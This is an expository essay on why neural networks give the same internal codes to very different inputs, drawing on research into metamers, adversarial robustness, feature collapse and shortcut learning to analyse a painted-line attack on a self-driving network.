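Some loss of information is unavoidable. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10 bits, while Caffenet's 154,587 input values take about 1.2 million bits. A network that recognises dogs in any pose has to give the same answer for a huge number of different images.

A small linear map shows how this happens. Suppose three pixels have brightness values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ between 0 and 10, and two units compute

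*u*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *u*₂ = *x*₂ + *x*₃.

The input (2, 5, 1) has the code (7, 6). If we add *t* to the outer pixels and subtract *t* from the middle one, both sums stay the same, so every input of the form

(2 + *t*, 5 − *t*, 1 + *t*)

has this code. With *t* = −1 the input is (1, 6, 0), a bright spot between two dark pixels. With *t* = 5 it is (7, 0, 6), a dark gap between two bright ones. The units give exactly the same response to opposite patterns.

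A linear map from *n* inputs to *m* units ignores at least *n* − *m* independent directions of change in the input. A linear map with as many inputs as Caffenet and as many units as its FC7 layer would ignore at least 150,491 directions. Caffenet isn't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but its units also discard information by replacing negative totals with zero. Totals of −1 and −50 both become 0, and no later layer can recover the difference.

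### The same scores for a different picture

A classifier can keep all the information in an image until its last step. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, whose last layer has as many activations as the image has colour values. Running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. On ImageNet, it uses only 1,000 of these activations as class scores. It misclassified 29.5% of test images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so it was reasonably accurate for its time.

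If *F* is the network, *z_s* the class scores of one image and *z_n* the ignored activations of another, the picture

*x*′ = *F*⁻¹(*z_s*, *z_n*)

has exactly the scores of the first image. It looked like the second. Jacobsen and colleagues could therefore replace the visible content of almost any image without changing any of its 1,000 scores.

Their abstract describes this as leaving the hidden activations unchanged, which is too strong for this network. Two different images never have the same complete last-layer code in an invertible network, so only the activations that determine the label match. They got similar results with ResNet-152, an ordinary network, by using gradients to match one image's scores, but not its hidden activations, to another's.

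The ignored activations still contained information about the class, even though the network's label didn't depend on them. On MNIST digits, a second classifier that used only those activations misclassified 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. It rewards confidence in the correct label, so once a few features are enough to predict the label, the network gains little by using others. To test this, they added an easy clue to each training image of a digit. In one version, a single pixel's position indicated the class, and in the other, each class had its own background texture. They then removed the pixel from the test images or paired the textures with digits at random.

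They also tried a new loss. It trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored activations and penalises the main network when this succeeds, which pushes information about the class into the scores. These are the percentages of errors on the changed test images:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
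| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

All three networks made almost no errors while the clue was present. When the clue was a single pixel, removing it left the digits perfectly readable, but the ResNet then got most of them wrong. The largest improvements Jacobsen and colleagues report for the new loss, about 38 and 28 percentage points, are measured against the ResNet. Within the invertible network, the new loss reduced errors by about 22 and 14 points, but it didn't make the network rely mainly on the digit when a texture was available.

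The painted lines may have worked for a similar reason. If a dark edge across the lane was always a kerb in the training data, the driving network could fit that data without distinguishing kerbs from paint. The lines could then produce much of the same code as a kerb without exploiting any special weakness. A researcher could test this by searching for other pictures with the same code as a left-hand bend and checking whether some of them contain paint instead of a kerb.

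### Metamers that people can't recognise

Matching all the activations of a hidden layer is a stricter test than matching class scores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) matched hidden-layer activations in ten vision models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, metamers are physically different things that look or sound the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. A model metamer has nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer.

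To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues adjusted random noise until its activations matched a photograph's, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, but without penalties that favour natural-looking pictures. Unlike a feature adversary, a metamer didn't have to stay close to another photograph. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and if the model put the metamer and the photograph in the same class.

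They then showed the metamers and the original photographs to people, who chose one of 16 categories for each. People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, which looked much like the originals. Their accuracy fell almost to chance (6.25%) for metamers from the last layers, although the models still recognised these as accurately as the photographs. People's answers for late-layer metamers had no reliable pattern, so they weren't consistently mistaking them for something else.

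Metamers from the late layers of four self-supervised models, which train without labels, were equally unrecognisable. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not solve the problem either. Two speech-recognition networks showed the same pattern. Metamers from their late layers sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word.

Other vision models also mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of different models, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones other models recognised best. If recognising objects required a network to ignore the differences between a metamer and the original image, other good networks should ignore them too. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the shared codes come from peculiarities of the individual network.

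These experiments show that the code in a late layer doesn't determine what a picture looks like, but they can't show how common each kind of metamer is, because a gradient search from noise may find some kinds more easily than others. Producing recognisable metamers would also prove little, since a network that copied its input unchanged would do so perfectly but couldn't classify anything.

### How the search affects the answer

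Earlier studies disagreed about whether late codes preserve what people see. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced much of the disagreement to the search for matching pictures. They call such pictures identically represented inputs. If *g*(*x*) is the network's code for an image *x*, and *x_t* is the target photograph, the search minimises

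‖*g*(*x_t*) − *g*(*x*)‖ / ‖*g*(*x_t*)‖ + λ*R*(*x*).

The first term measures how badly the codes match. The second steers the search toward certain pictures, and λ sets its strength. Nanda and colleagues compared three versions of the search: a plain one with *R* = 0, one steered toward smooth, natural-looking pictures, and one steered toward pictures that look unlike the photograph.

Each search began with noise. The researchers then measured how often the result looked more like the photograph than like that noise, in percent:

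| Network | Plain search | Natural-looking | Unlike the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, ordinary | 0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, adversarially trained | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |

For the adversarially trained ResNet18, the result falls from 79.0% to 0.3% when only the search changes. A researcher would conclude from the natural-looking search alone that the code preserves most of what people see, but would conclude the opposite from the last search alone.

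The percentages come from LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that itself uses neural networks. Nanda and colleagues checked it against people's judgements, but only for the plain search. The LPIPS ranking of the networks was much like people's, but its scores were often lower. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, people matched 99.5% of the results to the photograph, compared with 53.6% for LPIPS. The last column is even less certain, because that search used LPIPS to make the pictures look different. Some of them may have low LPIPS similarity scores but still resemble the photograph to a person.

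Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks. The search for dissimilar pictures instead tests whether a code guarantees a certain appearance, and a single real counterexample can show that it doesn't. The same caution applies to the late-layer reconstructions by Sabour and colleagues, whose method also favoured natural-looking pictures.

### What adversarial training changes

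In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) repeated the code-copying experiment on the last hidden layer of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. At first, they did not limit how much the starting image could change. The result often still looked like the starting image when they used the ordinary network, but it came to resemble the target when they used the adversarially trained one, even if the target's class was missing from the training data.

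Limiting the size of the change made the difference clearer. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's code close to the target's, while the robust network needed a change much larger than those it had learned to resist in training. That larger change also made the image look like the target, even though adversarial training directly teaches a network only to resist small changes.

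Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training also made networks' metamers significantly more recognisable to people. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Other networks recognised the adversarially trained networks' metamers better too, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the peculiarities of individual networks. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition after adversarial training, which may be one reason.

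Greater robustness doesn't guarantee more recognisable metamers, though. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. They also compared two modified versions of the classifier AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often. Similarly, in the table from Nanda and colleagues, the robust VGG16 scored 0.3% with the plain search and the robust ResNet18 scored 63.3%, although their accuracy under attack was nearly the same, at 48.4% and 50.9%.

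Robust training can make a network ignore too much. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist bounded changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks than undefended ones. If a change within the bound makes a person see a different digit, a network that has learned to ignore all changes of that size will keep the old label. This is compatible with robust networks having more recognisable metamers, since training may remove many strange shared codes far from the original image while making the network too insensitive to changes close to it.

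Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, examined where in the network the codes change. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. For each layer, the codes form the rows of a table, *X* or *Y*, after subtracting the average code. Multiplying each table by its transpose gives the dot products between every pair of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two results:

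CKA = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖).

A value of 1 means that the layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. Cianfarani and colleagues used this measure to compare the codes of ordinary images with those of their attacked versions. In ordinary networks, the codes stayed very similar through up to the first third of the layers, then diverged until their similarity was close to zero at the end. In robust networks, they stayed similar throughout. The layers of robust networks, even those far apart, also resembled one another more than the layers of ordinary networks did, which the researchers interpret as a lack of specialisation.

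An attack can succeed even when CKA similarity is high. On CIFAR-10, the robust network classified 87.6% of ordinary test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. CKA summarises the arrangement of many images, so it can stay high while small shifts move individual images into the wrong class.

### Current robustness and its cost

More recent networks do better under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 with a standard set of attacks that make changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 70.69% accuracy under attack for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, which means the network still gets about three in ten images wrong. That network ranked fifth in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), behind a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, so the best score is at least 70.69%. The 98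 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this part of the leaderboard all date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not reflect the newest methods.

Robust training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. The fairest way to measure the drop is to compare the same architecture with and without robust training, as *VanillaBench* does. Cianfarani and colleagues found a drop from 94.9% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Nanda and colleagues report a drop from 76.1% to 62.8%. These networks are older than the leaders on RobustBench, so the best robust networks today may lose a different amount of accuracy.

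### Can small changes fool people too?

People seem immune to most adversarial examples, but researchers had mainly tested people with changes designed for ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead altered photographs to change a robust network's answer. They showed each photograph for a fifth of a second to people recruited online. The 119 participants chose among nine animal categories.

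The largest changes in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of this size hardly affect what people recognise, and changes designed with an ordinary network also had little effect. But when the researchers designed the changes with a network that had moderate adversarial training, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

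Blending in a real photograph from the target category, under the same limit on total change, had almost no effect. The changes generated using the robust network were therefore unusually efficient at altering what people recognised. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes" and suggest that they exist near most images.

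These changes are small compared with the distance between two photographs, but large by the standards of adversarial examples. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values, would shift each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Sabour and colleagues usually allowed at most 10 steps, which limits the length to about 15. The changes could also add visible parts of an animal. Participants had to choose the best category, not say whether the picture looked altered. Someone who answered "fish" may therefore have noticed fish-like shapes painted over a dog, which would make the answer a reasonable description of the new picture.

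The experiment therefore shows that fairly small, carefully structured changes to an image can alter people's judgements, and that robust networks can predict which changes will work. It doesn't show that people make the mistakes ordinary networks make after changes too faint to notice. People also needed changes about twice as strong as a robust network did for the same effect. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that such changes can make people see any image as any category, and the 60% success rate suggests that in some cases no such change exists or the networks failed to find it.

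Testing people for strange shared codes is harder than testing networks. Making a metamer by gradient search requires the activations for each trial image and their gradients, which nobody can obtain from a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such codes are unavoidable, because changes to training and architecture made them less common in networks. That result shows that a recognition system can have fewer of them, but it doesn't show that people do. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's responses as feedback. This method doesn't need their internal activity, but it can explore far fewer pictures than a gradient search.

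## What kind of failure of generalisation is this?

A network generalises if it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. These inputs may be new examples of a familiar kind, such as other photographs from the collection the training photographs came from, or they may be of a kind that training never included, such as a road with black lines across the lane. A network can do very well on the first and still fail on the second.

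A network may process an unfamiliar input as it would a familiar one, give a default answer, or produce activations unlike any in training. Researchers have observed all three. The response depends on the network, its training data and whether someone designed the input to cause an error.

### Why a high test score offers no protection

Test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the training data. If only one in a million of those inputs is of some type, a network can fail on every input of that type and lose only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. An adversarial example can belong to such a type even though it is very close to an ordinary photograph, because ordinary photographs almost never contain its pattern of small changes.

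A test score also can't show which of two rules a model has learned if the rules agree on familiar inputs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with models that learn sin(*x*) from values of *x* between −π and π. In that range, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of *x*, differs from the sine by less than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. If the measurements contain errors much larger than 0.007, no realistic test within the training range can show which of the two a model has learned.

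Likewise, if kerbs were the only long dark edges on the driving network's training and test roads, the network could complete its test routes whether it had learned to avoid kerbs or dark edges in general.

### Three responses and their signs

The three responses predict different activations and outputs:

| Response | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken familiarity | Close to those of a particular training situation | Suited to that situation, often with high confidence |
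| Default answer | Weak in the later layers, and similar for many unfamiliar inputs | Close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input |
| New state | Far from those of any training situation, and possibly stronger | Hard to predict, and possibly more extreme than in training |

The output alone rarely shows which kind of failure occurred, since a default answer may happen to suit some familiar situation. An attacked image may also produce unusual activations in the middle layers but familiar ones in the final layers.

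A network should often give an unfamiliar input a familiar code. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows that replacing *x* with the pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) puts unfamiliar values on the same circle as familiar ones. For example, 7 lies outside the training range but gets the same pair as 0.717, which lies inside it. Similarly, a driving network needs to give a kerb in a new town much the same code as a kerb in the training town. Giving a black line that code is a mistake because the line differs from a kerb in a way that matters for driving.

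The robot that lost to an opponent lying on the ground is the best example of a new state, since its activations were unlike those of normal play. Outputs can also become extreme. A network whose units replace negative totals with zero computes a function made of straight pieces, and it continues along the last piece beyond the training data. If the output there rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in the input, raising the input by 10 will raise the output by 20, whether or not that result makes sense.

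### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same codes as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied it in models that combine a network with a Gaussian process. The network turns an image into a code, and the Gaussian process makes a prediction that is less certain the further the code is from the training codes. If an unfamiliar image gets a familiar code, the model is confident when it should be unsure.

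In one demonstration of the effect, the training data formed two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. An ordinary network learned to separate the clusters by squashing the whole plane onto a line. A point far from both clusters in the plane landed on top of the training data on the line.

In these models, the training objective itself encourages the squashing. Part of it is a penalty,

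log |*K* + σ²*I*|,

where *K* is a table of similarities between the training codes, σ² is the assumed noise, *I* is the identity matrix, and the bars stand for the determinant. For two codes with similarity *k* and a noise of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − *k*². It is 1.21 if the codes have nothing in common and 0.21 if they are identical, so training can lower the penalty by pushing codes together. Nothing in the objective keeps unfamiliar inputs out of the way.

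Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the network *f* roughly preserve distances between inputs:

*L*₁‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The lower limit stops different inputs from merging, and the upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large jump. Layers that add their input to their result, giving *x* + *g*(*x*), can meet both limits if *g* is restricted in how far it can stretch the difference between two inputs. For example, if *g* stretches the difference by a factor of at most 0.5, each layer multiplies the distance between the inputs by 0.5 to 1.5, and three such layers multiply it by 0.125 to 3.375.

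They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were less certain about photographs of house numbers. The last two columns give the chance that a model ranks a random house number as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so 50% is guessing:

| Model | Accuracy, no limits (%) | Accuracy, with limits (%) | Detection, no limits (%) | Detection, with limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
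| SV-DKL | 93.6 | 95.7 | 49.8 | 95.9 |
| GPDNN | 93.7 | 95.6 | 87.6 | 95.8 |

Without the limits, the two models had almost the same test accuracy, even though one could often detect house numbers and the other did no better than chance. The improvement in the models with limits may not come entirely from preserving distances, because those models also used a different, more modern architecture.

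Such a network can only approximately preserve distances between images, because its code has 640 numbers, far fewer than the image. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what matters, since a shadow across the road may change more pixels than a child stepping onto it.

Later tests gave mixed results. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that methods in this family detect unfamiliar data well, but that their confidence stopped matching their accuracy as inputs gradually changed. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports that similar limits raised one detector's score on very unfamiliar images from 0.676 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. The limits lowered the score of another detector, which uses no labels, from 0.305 to 0.202.

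The same paper compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks of one architecture. The label-free detector's score fell from 0.839 with the ordinary network to between 0.509 and 0.622 with the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training makes a network's codes correspond better to what people see, but here it made unfamiliar images harder to detect. The paper links the drop to the adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on ordinary images.

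### Why ordinary training discards useful differences

Ordinary classifiers have no Gaussian process, but they can also give unfamiliar inputs codes that resemble those of training inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, and its codes for the two overlapped heavily. A standard method based on distances between codes scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the training classes, barely above chance.

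Li and colleagues also tested four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a simple detector on the codes of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. The detectors still could not fully separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining errors irreducible, which may be too strong, since a detector that wasn't limited to a flat boundary might do better.

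The problem can be worse when all the training images are of one kind. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide an image's features into those that identify its class, *x_y*, and those that identify its domain, *x_d*, such as being a microscope image of tissue. They assume that the two are independent and that training minimises

*I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*),

where *I* measures shared information, *z* is the code, *y* is the label and β sets the balance. Information about the domain raises the first term. It doesn't improve the second, because every training image has the same domain. The best code therefore contains none of it, or *I*(*x_d*; *z*) = 0.

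Real training doesn't compress this thoroughly. Yang and colleagues did not measure the information in the codes directly, but their detection results fit the theory. They trained a ResNet-50 on images of colon tissue and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The same threshold also accepted 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of photographs of textures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) likewise describes a severe loss of dimensions in codes after training on a single domain.

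### When outputs drift towards a default

Many unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect and leave the network with little to respond to. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input:

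*f*\* = argmin_*f* (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y_i*),

where *L* is the loss and *y_i* are the *N* training labels. For a classifier this is the frequency of each class, and for a network trained on squared error it is the average label.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, including drawings of ImageNet objects and reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the original network's outputs generally were to the constant.

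The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions that training inputs use. Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, 0) and a constant of 1. A familiar code of (10, 1) gives 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6, while an unfamiliar code of (1, 10) has the same length but gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. Over several layers, the signal from the input fades and the constants largely determine the output. They observed this fading in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without the usual steps that rescale activations.

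A designer can make abstaining the default. In one test, the network predicted the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing a class without using the image earns −3.5 on average, so the default is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier has no option to abstain, so it still chooses a class.

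Images of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method are an exception to this pattern. They moved the outputs further from the default and strengthened the activations in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the input with the network's weights, the opposite of what happens with most unfamiliar inputs.

The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Blurring the images moved its outputs towards the default, but adding noise to the images raised the estimated age. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this, but if they are right, the same network can fall back on a default for one kind of damage and respond to another kind as if it were a familiar feature.

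*Exactness at Inference* (2026) relates these results to networks whose outputs grow without limit. It predicts that networks will drift to the default when the input has many dimensions, when layers rescale their activations, or when the outputs are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. It also warns that a default can be more dangerous than a wild answer because it looks plausible. For example, a car that steers by its default might seem to be driving normally until it reaches a bend.

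### Which response did the painted lines cause?

The lines changed the steering from +0.58 to −0.18. If the network's signal had merely faded towards zero, the steering would have stopped at or before zero. A drift towards a default could explain the change only if that default were −0.18 or further left.

Boloor's group did not report the average steering in training, so we can't rule this out from their papers, but it seems unlikely. If straight driving has a steering value of about 0 and left-hand bends about −0.24, as in the group's example, an average of −0.18 would require three-quarters of the frames to show left-hand bends and none to show right-hand ones. The network also receives the car's speed, which stays familiar even when the road is unfamiliar, so its default might be the average for frames at that speed. Even then, those frames would have to be mostly left turns.

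The way the lines were found is another reason to doubt that the network fell back on a default steering value. They came from a search for the largest effect on steering, whereas Kang and colleagues saw the drift mostly with images that nobody had optimised to cause an error. If the network were falling back on a default, very different unfamiliar patterns should push the steering towards the same value, but the strongest double lines all had similar angles, and many others had little effect.

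The deconvolution pictures can't show whether the activations weakened, as they would if they were fading, because the group kept the 200 largest activations regardless of their size. Mistaken familiarity and a new state both remain possible, and the steering fits either. Comparison with training frames would distinguish the two, and could also settle the question of a default if researchers recorded the lengths of the codes as well as the distances between them.

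### How a dark edge could come to stand for a kerb

If the network did mistake the lines for a kerb, shortcut learning could explain why. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning. The digit classifiers that relied on a single added pixel are a simple example.

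A dark edge would be a convenient shortcut for a driving network because a small filter can detect it, while recognising a kerb by its height requires combining cues from a wide part of the image. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports that networks generally tend to learn easier features when those are enough to classify the training images. The network's actual rule must be narrower than "avoid dark edges", and might apply only to edges at certain angles and positions in the view.

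Research on imitation learning explains the same mistake in terms of cause and effect. The training data show what the expert saw and did, but not which part of what the expert saw caused the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes how an imitator can therefore pick the wrong cause. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves one of them.

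A driver's own previous action is a common false cause. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines imitators that see several past frames. If an expert keeps the steering almost unchanged in 95 of 100 consecutive frames, a network that infers the last action and repeats it will be nearly right in those 95 but fail in the other five, which include the start of every turn. The driver that Boloor's group attacked sees only one frame, so it has less chance to learn this rule, though its speed input may reveal something about recent actions.

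Researchers can find the true cause by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. De Haan and colleagues trained imitators under different assumptions about which inputs matter, then used targeted interventions to choose among them. They found signs of causal confusion in natural settings but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones.

Painting lines on a road is an intervention too, because it adds a dark edge without adding a kerb. An expert would drive on, but the network swerved, so it was responding to something that does not guide the expert. The swerve alone doesn't establish that the network represented the lines as a kerb.

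### Does more diverse training data help?

Boloor and colleagues concluded that designers should consider more diverse training samples, but they did not retrain the network to test whether this would help. They attribute the network's ability to recover from a swerve to training in which the car's starting position varied at random. That training did not teach it to ignore lines painted on the road. If the network responds to the lines as it would to a road edge that it is drifting towards, learning to recover may even have made the attack easier.

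More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which systems learned the goals of three robot tasks from people's preferences between pairs of examples. Even with many comparisons, the systems confused causes with things that merely accompanied them. If the cup stands next to the bowl in every example, the robot can learn to rely on the bowl instead of the cup, whether it sees a hundred examples or a million.

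Data pooled from many places can still let a network learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined OXE, the largest open collection of robot data, and found little variety within each of its component datasets and clear gaps between them. Suppose one laboratory films robots from the left as they pick up cups, and another films them from the right as they pick up bowls. The pooled data contain two objects and two viewpoints, but a network can still use the viewpoint to decide which object to pick up. To remove this correlation, the data must also include cups filmed from the right and bowls filmed from the left.

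Yang and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of what broad training does and doesn't restore. They compared the codes of a ResNet-50 trained on a single domain with those of DINOv2, a model trained on a wide variety of images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that a nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted, averaged over ten datasets:

| Codes used by the detector | Images from other domains | New classes within the domain |
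|---|---|---|
| Single-domain ResNet-50 | 25.8 | 64.4 |
| DINOv2 without further training | 0.9 | 79.7 |
| DINOv2 first, then the ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 64.3 |

DINOv2 almost never confused, for example, a satellite image with a handwritten digit, but it was worse than the specialised network at detecting an unfamiliar type of land in a satellite image. It had learned from broad training to distinguish between domains, but not to make the finer distinctions within each. The ResNet-50 had also started from broad training on ImageNet, so further training on one domain can apparently undo some of the benefit of broad training.

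Li and colleagues similarly argue that larger models and datasets don't remove the underlying problem, because training a model to make one set of distinctions doesn't guarantee that it will learn any others. A model trained on broad data may still learn many useful distinctions by chance, as DINOv2 did.

The obvious remedy for the painted lines is to train on enough roads with harmless paint. If one frame in 10,000 has such lines and the network's steering is off by 0.76 in each, as it was in the attacked right turn, the average squared error rises by only 0.76²/10,000, or about 0.00006. An ordinary error of 0.05 in every frame would add 0.0025, over 40 times as much, so training would do little to correct the mistake. Showing lines more often, or giving those frames more weight, would strengthen the correction.

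Even then, the network might learn only that thin black lines are harmless and still swerve at stains or shadows. The simulated robot that trained further against its fallen opponent learned to resist that opponent, but a new opponent found another way to beat it.

Other methods try to direct the network to what matters instead of training it on every exception. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide a network trained by imitation. It also discusses an earlier method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Gaze records may train a driving network to attend to the kerb, but they don't show it how a kerb differs from a painted line.

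A fair test of diverse training data would leave some kinds of marking out of training. Researchers could train one driving network with lines at some angles and widths, and another with many kinds of harmless marking, then search for new attacks on both using lines, stains and shadows that neither had seen. If only the lines included in training became harmless, the data would have corrected one specific confusion and left the others. If the second network also resisted unfamiliar kinds of marking, it would probably have learned something more general about what makes an edge a kerb.
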